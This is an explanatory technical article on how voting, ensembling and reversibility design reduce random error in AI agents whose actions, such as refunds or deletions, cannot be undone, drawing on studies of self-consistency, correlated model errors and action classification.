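# Reducing random error in AI agents whose actions cannot be undone

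## Why averaging over attempts fails when an action cannot be undone

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the situation, takes an action through a tool (such as a web search, a shell command or a call to a payment service), sees the result and continues. The model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can lead to different actions, and one may succeed where the other fails. When a model only answers questions, engineers can ask it the same question many times and combine the answers into one. A set of attempts or of different models combined this way is called an ensemble. It can remove a lot of random error but requires extra computation.

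Averaging over attempts requires that every attempt except the chosen one be discarded, a condition that is easy to overlook when the output is only text. An agent that sends a payment or deletes a database cannot discard the attempt afterwards. It therefore loses the reduction in random error that averaging provides, though averaging would not have removed its systematic error anyway.

### Random and systematic error

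Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias, or systematic error, recurs in every attempt at a task. Variance, or random error, differs from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model estimates how much a shop owes a customer, and each estimate is off by b + u, where b is the same every time and u scatters around zero with variance s². The squared error of one attempt is b² + 2bu + u². Over many attempts the middle term averages out to zero, because u does, which leaves

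error = bias² + variance = b² + s².

Now take the mean of E independent attempts. The shared b comes through untouched. The random parts add up to a sum with variance E × s², and dividing that sum by E divides its variance by E². The result is

error of the mean = b² + s²/E.

With a bias of $2 and a random spread (standard deviation) of $10, a single estimate has an expected squared error of 104. Averaging 25 estimates reduces this to 8, and averaging 100 reduces it to 5, but it can't fall below 4, the square of the bias. Averaging helps less if the random errors are positively correlated across attempts.

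Averaging can leave most of the error in place. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate to 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and collected 2.51 million answers. Combining thirty answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been free of bias on each question, combining thirty would have cut it by 74 to 79%. Taking the median or a trimmed mean does not help, because no such rule removes an error that all the answers share. These were small models estimating hard quantities, and averaging removes more of the error on other tasks. But one can't assume that thirty attempts will help much without first checking how much of their error is shared.

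### Voting instead of averaging

Multiple-choice answers cannot be averaged, so the usual method is to take a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard form in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many separate chains of reasoning, and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers from a fixed set, because counting votes requires knowing which answers are the same.

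Voting over repeated samples works when the right answer is the single most likely one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives two such cases. When a model is right more than half the time, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of samples grows. The right answer can also win when the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered over many values.

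When a wrong answer is the most likely one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the test GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Large gains on a minority of questions almost completely hid these losses in the average, and the first model's overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. The same happens with agents' actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analyses 8,000 runs and finds 61 pairings of a model with a hard task in which the model acted consistently from run to run. In 52 of them, it was consistently wrong.

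Self-consistency was also introduced when models were much weaker, and it now improves scores on older tests only slightly. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) combined 20 samples from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and gained 0.4% on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Combining 15 samples from Gemini-2.5-Pro raised its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 98% to 99.6%. Token costs rose about twentyfold and fifteenfold, respectively. Loo concludes that the expense is hard to justify, which seems right for mathematics homework. But going from 98% to 99.6% removes four in five errors, though that is only a handful of questions, and errors matter most to someone whose agent moves money.

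### The "Hot Mess" study

How much any of this could help an agent depends on how much of its error is random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured that share as part of a larger study of whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. The measurements are useful whatever one thinks of that question.

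Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, with both summed over a set of questions. It ranges from 0, when a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from variation between attempts. The model stays fixed here, so the randomness comes from sampling and, on the multiple-choice tests, from the choice of worked examples in the prompt. In textbook treatments of variance, the randomness comes from retraining the model many times.

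The team took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it took three samples with each of ten random sets of worked examples. For SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software by editing files and running commands, it ran every task thirty times and used unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) to measure success. A unit test that fails in all thirty runs contributes only bias. One that passes in fifteen runs and fails in fifteen has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias² and 0.25 is variance. For multiple-choice answers, the main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. The Brier score, the squared distance between the model's answer probabilities and the right answer, gave similar results.

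The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. On every task, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The team points out that sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty, so they also split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had markedly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Model size had no clear effect. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and, if anything, higher on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Setting a higher reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models, but the effect was far smaller than that of natural variation in length.

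*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear relation to how full the model's working memory was.

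Hägele and colleagues ran a small test of ensembling with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 samples for every question, each giving a probability for every answer option. They averaged these probabilities within ten ensembles of size E and measured how much the ten averages differed. The ensembles shared no samples, so E could be at most 32. As E grew, variance fell as 1/E and bias stayed the same, as the formula predicts, so error-incoherence fell too. But they call ensembling impractical for action loops in the world, "since state can typically not be reset". They add that random error tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it on the way, and that irreversible actions often make correction impossible.

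### What the critics dispute, and what is left

RobertM (2026) sharply criticized the study in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. RobertM objected that "incoherent" ordinarily describes an agent that is confused or works against itself, while the study uses "incoherence" for the share of an agent's error that comes from variance. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, though it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that returns the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM rejected the study's inferences about future superintelligent systems, but granted that the study could honestly have been presented as showing a rise in incoherence with task length.

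A further post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argued that the experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* are also consistent with conclusions other than the paper's. Question difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with more erratic answers, though the comparison within single questions is some evidence against this. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to clarify that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error. The paper's later text uses "error-incoherence", while the conference abstract still uses "incoherence".

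The ensembling result holds whatever the ratio is called. Repeated samples from a fixed model on a fixed question are independent by construction, so the variance of their mean must fall as 1/E, where E is the number of samples. The experiment confirmed this arithmetic on one model and one test. RobertM's imaginary model also illustrates why builders need to know an agent's total error to judge whether it needs a remedy, even if they can use the ratio to identify which remedy could work.

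It is much less certain how large the random share is in a current agent. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones. Newer evidence also points the other way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, changing nothing else, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, and for the larger model on MATH-500 it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. Matching wrong answers can win a vote, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

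Althoubi's result and the Hot Mess result can both be true. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives the same wrong answer the other half, it has high variance by Hägele and colleagues' measure, even though its errors are as concentrated as possible by Althoubi's. A vote on that question has a 50% chance of being right, however many samples go into it. High variance therefore does not guarantee that voting will work, so developers have to examine the errors their agent makes on its own tasks.

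### The assumption that breaks

Averaging and voting work only if losing attempts have no lasting effects, a condition the formulas leave out. Thirty answers to an exam question meet this condition, and so do thirty runs on SWE-bench, because each run can start from a fresh copy of the same code. Without such copies, nobody could have measured the agents' variance on SWE-bench.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for agents that decline to act when they lack grounds, makes the same distinction between answers and actions. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. The effects of an agent's action persist, and an early irreversible step limits what later steps can repair. Irreversibility comes in degrees, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts into classes. Here, "irreversible action" has its strict meaning: an action after which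 no available step restores the earlier state of the world.

Actions also cannot be averaged the way estimates can. If a model estimates a refund at $40 and then at $60, the mean estimate is $50, but an agent that pays both amounts has paid $100.

Averaging requires several independent draws at the point where the random error enters, but those draws don't have to be irreversible actions. If the error enters when the model decides what to do, a proposal contains it as fully as the finished action would, and the agent can discard as many proposals as it likes. It can also discard simulated outcomes, and real actions taken in a copy of the environment that nobody depends on.

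### A refund agent

In a simple example, a refund agent takes twelve steps for each customer, and the last step sends money. In 95% of cases, the model interprets the shop's policy correctly, and each sample of the last step is right with probability 0.8. In the other 5%, it misinterprets the policy, and each sample is right with probability 0.1. Within each case, all wrong samples give the same wrong refund.

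| Case | Share of cases | Chance that one sample is right | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has understood the policy | 95% | 0.8 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 19.0% |
| Model has misread the policy | 5% | 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% |
| All cases | 100% | | 23.5% |

An agent that acts on a single sample therefore errs 23.5% of the time. On the Brier version of error-incoherence, about two thirds of that error is variance (0.313 out of 0.470). Carrying out the last step five times would send the customer five payments, and even if the agent had understood the policy, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them was wrong. Voting over proposed refunds before paying one does reduce the error. As the number of votes grows, the right refund wins in nearly all of the 95% of cases where the agent understands the policy and loses in nearly all of the 5% where it misreads it, so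 the error rate levels off near 5%. The misreading is a bias, so voting does not correct it and instead makes a model that is wrong nine times in ten wrong almost every time.

Several designs let an agent discard something other than an action it has already carried out. In the simplest, the model proposes the next step many times, and the agent commits, or carries out for real, only the candidate with the most votes. First-to-ahead-by-k voting keeps sampling until one candidate has k more votes than any other. An arbiter, a further model call that reads the candidates and picks one, can replace the count. A world model predicts what the environment would return if the agent acted, so the agent can drop a step whose predicted result is bad. With a fork, an isolated copy of the environment's current state, the agent can rehearse the whole task N times and keep the attempt that a checker scores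 highest, which is called best-of-N. Checkpoint and rollback means saving the environment's state and later returning to it. Where no return is possible, a compensating action, such as a refund after a charge, offsets the damage without erasing it. Shadow execution runs the agent on live inputs while the surrounding software records its actions without carrying them out, so people can count the mistakes before any of them costs money. The agent can also abstain, which means declining to act and handing the case to a person. Abstaining unless at least four samples out of five agree would stop only about 8% of the misread cases, because in those cases nine samples in ten, on average, name the same wrong refund.

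## Finding out whether the agent's errors are random

The builder of the refund agent would not know in advance that the model misreads the policy in 5% of cases. Running each case once would show an error rate of about 23.5%, but not how much of it a vote could remove. To measure both, the builder can run each case many times somewhere harmless, such as a test copy of the shop's system that makes no real payments.

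### Repeating each task from the same starting point

The builder collects tasks that resemble the agent's real work and have a known correct outcome, then runs the agent on each one 10 to 30 times. This gives only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate on any one task. If the agent succeeds half the time, ten runs will usually produce between two and eight successes, and thirty runs between ten and twenty. Totals over a hundred tasks vary much less, so the builder bases the decision about voting on them.

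Every run of a task has to begin from the same state. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists sources of variation in an agent besides the random choice of words. The company serving the model may batch requests differently or change the model version, and a customer usually can't prevent this by fixing a random seed. The model may receive different text because a search returned other documents or the agent's memory changed. Timeouts and retries can change the steps the software takes, and the database or web page the agent consults may have changed since the last run. Hydari and Iqbal suggest freezing the retrieved documents, memory and tool list, and replaying recorded tool outputs. To predict the benefit of voting, a builder should leave the word sampling as it will be in service and freeze the rest, because all the votes on a real case would use the same database at the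 same moment.

Earlier runs must not affect later ones. If the first run issues a refund in a shared test database, the refund is already paid when the second run starts, so the two runs are not independent.

A sampling setting that isn't fully applied can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta at first found that Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in more than 99% of runs. The provider's service was not fully applying the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is, unless a second setting accompanied it. Even at a temperature of zero, runs can differ. Five runs of Llama 3.1 70B at that setting followed 2.3 distinct action sequences on average.

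For each run, the builder records every action with its arguments, every tool result and the final outcome. The builder then compares runs of the same task to find the first step where they diverge. For example, if they usually diverge at the first search, a clearer instruction about searching may remove much of the variance at no extra cost per run. Finally, the builder counts how many tasks fall into each of four groups, based on whether the runs agree and whether the most common outcome is right.

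Tasks on which every run seems to fail are worth checking by hand. Mehta inspected the 52 cases in which a model looked consistently wrong on a hard question. In about 30% of them, the model's answer was right but written differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

### Eight thousand runs of a question-answering agent

Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer. Over ten runs of the same question, it followed 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences on average, depending on the model.

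| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three | Majority of ten | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
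| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |

A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. An agent that abstained this way would hand about four cases in ten to a person and still get roughly one in eight of the others wrong.

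Those remaining errors come from tasks on which the runs agree on a wrong answer. Mehta calls a task consistent if its ten runs followed at most two action sequences. Between 5.5 and 10% of tasks were both consistent and wrong. They made up 61% of the tasks that Claude got wrong after majority voting but only 25% of Llama's, which helps explain why Llama gained the most from voting.

Gemini's results show why a builder should compare outcomes as well as actions. When consistency was measured by action sequences, 9% of tasks were consistent and wrong for both Gemini and GPT-5. But the accuracy and coverage figures imply that three Gemini runs gave the same wrong answer to about 17% of questions, compared with 7% for GPT-5. Gemini must often have reached the same wrong answer through different actions.

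Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong actions, such as a search for the wrong person, that commit the agent to a wrong course. This explanation seems incomplete, because if the early mistake were random, most other runs would avoid it and outvote the run that made it. Voting fails only when most runs make the same mistake, or different mistakes that lead to the same answer. The measured divergence fits this reading. Runs of Claude and GPT-5 had diverged by the second step on only 4 to 6% of questions, while Llama's had diverged on half.

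Agreement between runs was still a better warning of failure than the confidence the models stated when asked. Given one question that the agent got right and one that it got wrong, agreement identified the failure 65 to 74% of the time for the three models tested. Stated confidence did so 48 to 55% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement predicts failure partly because runs agree more on easy questions, and for Claude no link between agreement and accuracy remained once Mehta controlled for difficulty. Mehta also ran the models on 50 SWE-bench tasks and found the same ranking from most to least consistent, but did not test voting there.

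### An older study with much larger gains

In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) took a vote across 32 whole runs of an agent, which raised its score by about 20 percentage points on each of two tests, one about DNA sequences and one about the scientific literature. Most of the gain came from the first four runs. Contrary to Mehta, they suggest that an agent's runs vary more than plain answers do, which leaves more random error for a vote to remove. Consistent with this, a model without tools gained only about 10 points on the DNA test.

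Both accounts can be true if agents differ in how much of their error is random. The main agent in *Aviary* used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that the team had trained for the tasks, and small models tend to be erratic. But size can't be the only reason voting helped, because it also helped an agent built on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The tests also differed in answer format. Both *Aviary* tests were multiple-choice, so runs that reached the same answer always voted for the same option, while HotpotQA answers are free text and a difference in spelling can split the vote. Narayanan and colleagues also dropped runs that ended unsure or unfinished before counting votes. If an agent runs only once and doesn't finish, it gives no answer, but voting can still produce one from the other runs. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from replacing runs that had visibly failed,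 which a plain retry would also do. Neither study separates these causes, so a builder can't assume that another agent would gain as much as the agents in either study.

### Attempts that err together

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the attempts' errors are correlated. Suppose each of E attempts has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum then consists of E variances and E(E − 1) covariances. Dividing by E² gives

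variance of the mean = [Eσ² + E(E − 1)ρσ²] / E² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/E).

With ρ = 0.3 and E = 10, this is σ²(0.3 + 0.07) = 0.37σ², compared with 0.1σ² for ten independent attempts. A hundred attempts with the same correlation would reduce it to 0.307σ², and adding more can never reduce it below 0.3σ².

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives the same relation as an effective number of samples, E/(1 + (E − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3, ten attempts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3, however many attempts are made.

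Repeated samples on one fixed question are independent, so their errors are correlated only when measured across questions. This correlation arises because when the model misunderstands a question, every attempt at it errs in the same direction. If those biases average to zero across all the tasks, ρ equals bias²/(bias² + variance), which is 1 minus the error-incoherence that the Hot Mess study measured. Substituting this into the formula gives back bias² + variance/E.

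### Programs and models that fail on the same inputs

Even if one model's attempts share its biases, different models might have different biases. Software engineers hoped the same was true of human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected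 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, and warned that their result came from a single application.

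*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program. But more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two sound programs outvote. Voting did not help with a cluster of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. Most of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

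Language models that answer questions directly also tend to make errors on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured average pairwise error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 models on two sets of questions. At a correlation of 0.4, 15 models are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

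Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, it rose slightly. The reason lies in their formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

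joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each err 10% of the time err together on 4.2% of claims if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, and on 3.3% if ρ is 0.26. Halving both error rates while leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers the joint rate to 2.0%. In this example, making the models more accurate reduces joint errors more than making their errors less correlated.

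A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A vote can't be right when every voter is wrong, so the share of tasks on which all voters fail limits how accurate voting can be. Chen shows that pairwise correlations can't determine that share. On MATH-500, all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems and is hard to reconcile with the 98% accuracy that Loo recorded for Gemini-2.5-Pro alone on the same test, so automatic marking may have rejected some correct answers. A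 builder who has records of repeated runs can directly count the tasks on which every run failed, then inspect them.

### When voting makes the answer worse

Voting favours the answer a model gives most often. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting raises its accuracy when its most common wrong answer appears 30% of the time, and lowers it when that answer appears 45% of the time.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested very small models (at most a billion parameters) on mathematics problems, comparing a vote over five samples with a single answer produced without randomness. The vote turned a wrong answer right on 4 to 12.5% of problems and a right answer wrong on 3 to 10.5%. In one of eight combinations of model and test, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. In 80 to 90% of the cases where the vote turned a right answer wrong, the winning answer had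 at most two of the five votes. An agent should treat so few votes as a reason to abstain or sample further.

An answer can also be wrong when a large majority of samples agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each question in each run of the test. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement made an error only slightly less likely. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% where the samples agreed. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but agreement in a newer one also needs testing on the tasks in question before anyone relies on it.

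Sometimes a wrong answer wins the vote only because the right one appears in several forms. Suppose the refund agent should pay back $40, and its samples read "refund $40", "refund 40.00 USD" and "refund the full price" 20% of the time each, while 35% read "refund $60". If the software compares the proposals as text, the wrong refund wins. If it first converts each proposal to an amount and a recipient, the right refund wins with 60%. Mouzouni notes that merging equivalent answers can turn a vote that amplifies an error into one that removes it. But if the software merges too much, such as by filing all four proposals under "issue a refund", it would report unanimous agreement and hide the mistake. Fixed rules, such as comparing numbers or running code, are a safer way to match answers than asking another model.

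### Certifying reliability by repeated sampling

Repeated runs on tasks with known answers can also show how far to trust the most common answer. Mouzouni samates each of n such tasks several times, merges equivalent answers and counts the tasks on which the most common answer is acceptable. The "reliability level" is that count divided by n + 1. If the most common answer is acceptable on 470 of 500 tasks, the level is 93.8%, and one can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 92%. Across five models and five tests, the levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%.

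The figure applies only while the model stays the same and future tasks come from the same mix as the test tasks. Mouzouni's experiments covered systems that answer in a single turn, so they provide no evidence on agents that act over many steps. In those experiments, a model asked once to judge each answer approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones, so the marking needs care.

This method cannot rule out rare failures. After N runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence). Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in ten, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argues that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Combining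 separately written versions of the software does not solve this, because no feasible experiment can confirm that they fail independently at such low rates. If one wrong transfer in 10,000 would be intolerable, the builder needs to limit what the agent can do, whatever the test runs show.

### Which results justify paying for votes

The records can be used to estimate how much voting would improve accuracy. The gain is the share of tasks on which the most common outcome is right, minus the share of single runs that are right. For the refund agent, this is 95% − 76.5% = 18.5 points, so voting is probably worth its cost. For Claude in Mehta's study, the gain was 2 points for ten times the computation, and the money would be better spent on addressing the causes of the shared errors.

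The remedy for each task depends on the pattern of its runs.

| Pattern in 10 to 30 runs | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Runs agree and are right | One run is enough |
| Runs differ, and the right outcome is the most common | Pay for votes |
| Runs differ, and a wrong outcome is more common than the right one | Merge equivalent outcomes and count again; if the wrong one still wins, use a checker that can recognise the right one |
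| Runs differ, and none is right | Abstain when runs disagree, and improve the model or the information it receives |
| Runs agree and are wrong | Change the model or prompt, or add a checker that does not share the mistake |

Agreement on a wrong outcome is the most dangerous pattern when an agent's actions are irreversible, because neither a vote nor a rule that requires agreement will stop it. A second call to the same model is a weak check, since it may misread the policy in the same way. A check in ordinary code that compares the refund with the original payment would at least catch a refund that exceeds it.

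## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and making more of them undoable

A wrong action does little harm if the agent can undo it a minute later. Before adding votes or checkers, the builder should work out what it would take to undo each action the agent's tools allow. Sometimes a small change to a tool makes its actions much easier to undo.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. Some have no effect, such as reading a file or querying a database. (The paper calls these "idempotent", a word programmers normally use for any action that has the same effect when repeated.) A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a new file reverses its creation. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. Buying a plane ticket is compensable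 if the airline may cancel it for a fee. An irreversible action, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, has no practical compensation.

In the strict sense, compensable actions are irreversible too, so a clearer name for the last class is "uncompensable".

The classes concern only an action's effects on the outside world, because software can always cut the agent's own context back to an earlier point. Doing so can delete the agent's record of a payment, but it does not return the money.

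*Revisable by Design* also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools whose actions are reversible or have no effect. The ratio can mislead because it ignores how often the agent calls each tool. A refund agent with nine look-up tools and one payment tool scores 0.9, although it sends money in every case it completes.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes. The extra one, "hard to recover", covers actions that only another person, an outside process or unlimited effort could put right. They also set three conditions for calling an action restorable:

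1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is acting can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first condition and neither of the others.

The two papers disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible because the recipient cannot unread it. Each is right about some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong delivery date but cannot undo sending a medical record to a stranger. The builder should therefore sort messages by content and recipient as well as by tool.

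The following table applies the four classes to twelve actions.

| Action | Class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No effect | The query must not run a function that writes data |
| Edit a file after saving a copy | Reversible | Nobody else has edited the file since |
| Overwrite a file without saving a copy | Uncompensable | Compensable if someone can rewrite the contents |
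| Change a database entry after recording the old value | Reversible | No other program has acted on the new value |
| Change a database entry without recording the old value | Uncompensable | Compensable if other records contain the value |
| Move a file to a recycle bin | Reversible | Nothing has emptied the bin |
| Delete a database that has a separate backup | Compensable | Restoring it loses everything entered since the backup |
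| Delete a database together with its only backup | Uncompensable | The hosting company may hold another copy |
| Save an email as a draft | Reversible | No outsider can see the draft |
| Send an email | Compensable or uncompensable | Whether a correction would repair the harm |
| Charge a customer's card | Compensable | The company can refund the charge but may lose a fee |
| Pay a refund into a customer's bank account | Uncompensable once settled | Afterwards, the customer has to agree to return the money |

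### Why the same action can change class

The right-hand column matters because a tool's name is not enough to determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo methods on small artificial examples, and many of them failed under ordinary circumstances. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both edits. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

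In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but also destroyed the row. A recovery test that only compares the state before and after would count this as a success.

Git, a system that tracks versions of files, gave similar results. The usual command for undoing a commit (a saved version) worked in the ordinary case. If a merge was in progress, it lost Git's record of the merge. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the end of the branch and left the agent's in place. Even closing a browser tab did not always belong to the same class, because reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

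An action's class can also change simply because time passes. A traveller may be able to cancel a hotel room for free until a deadline and for a fee after it, but can recover nothing after the stay. The builder should therefore record each class with its conditions and expiry, and have the software check them immediately before the call. Waghmare and Sufi's software classifies an action with several effects by the worst one, and treats an unrecognised tool as irreversible.

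### Recognising destructive actions automatically

People can sort a few dozen tools by hand, but even careful labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI help, for 536 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. They rated 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, the new rating matched the draft for 75 and was more severe for 67.

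The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. These marks implied a different class from the draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools where the two could be compared. There is no mark for compensable actions. For 20 tools, relying on the marks would have skipped an approval that the draft labels required.

Labels don't help much when an agent uses ordinary websites, because a single tool, the mouse click, can open a menu or delete an account. The agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) has to tell these clicks apart. It proposes several actions on each page, tries the most promising, and returns to an earlier page if that fails. Returning works only if the earlier page still exists unchanged, so the agent needs to know when an action has permanently changed the site.

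Before acting, the software uses simple cues to flag actions that could be destructive. It flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key, except for buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It treats clicks on links, scrolling and most other actions as safe. The agent tries the safe actions before the flagged ones.

After the agent acts, the software checks which type of request the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally change something on the server. If the request indicates a change, the software marks all earlier pages as invalid and starts a new search from the current page, so the agent doesn't try to return to a state that no longer exists.

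With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Earlier agents that used the same model and a similar search completed 19 to 37%. It is less clear how much the handling of destructive actions contributed. On a subset of 155 tasks, adding a basic search with backtracking lowered the number completed from 85 to 80. The number stayed at 80 when the team added the checks for destructive actions and a faster way of returning to earlier pages. It rose to 91 only when they added the rule for choosing among actions, which includes putting off the destructive ones. These figures count completed tasks, not damage, so they can't show whether the agent did less harm.

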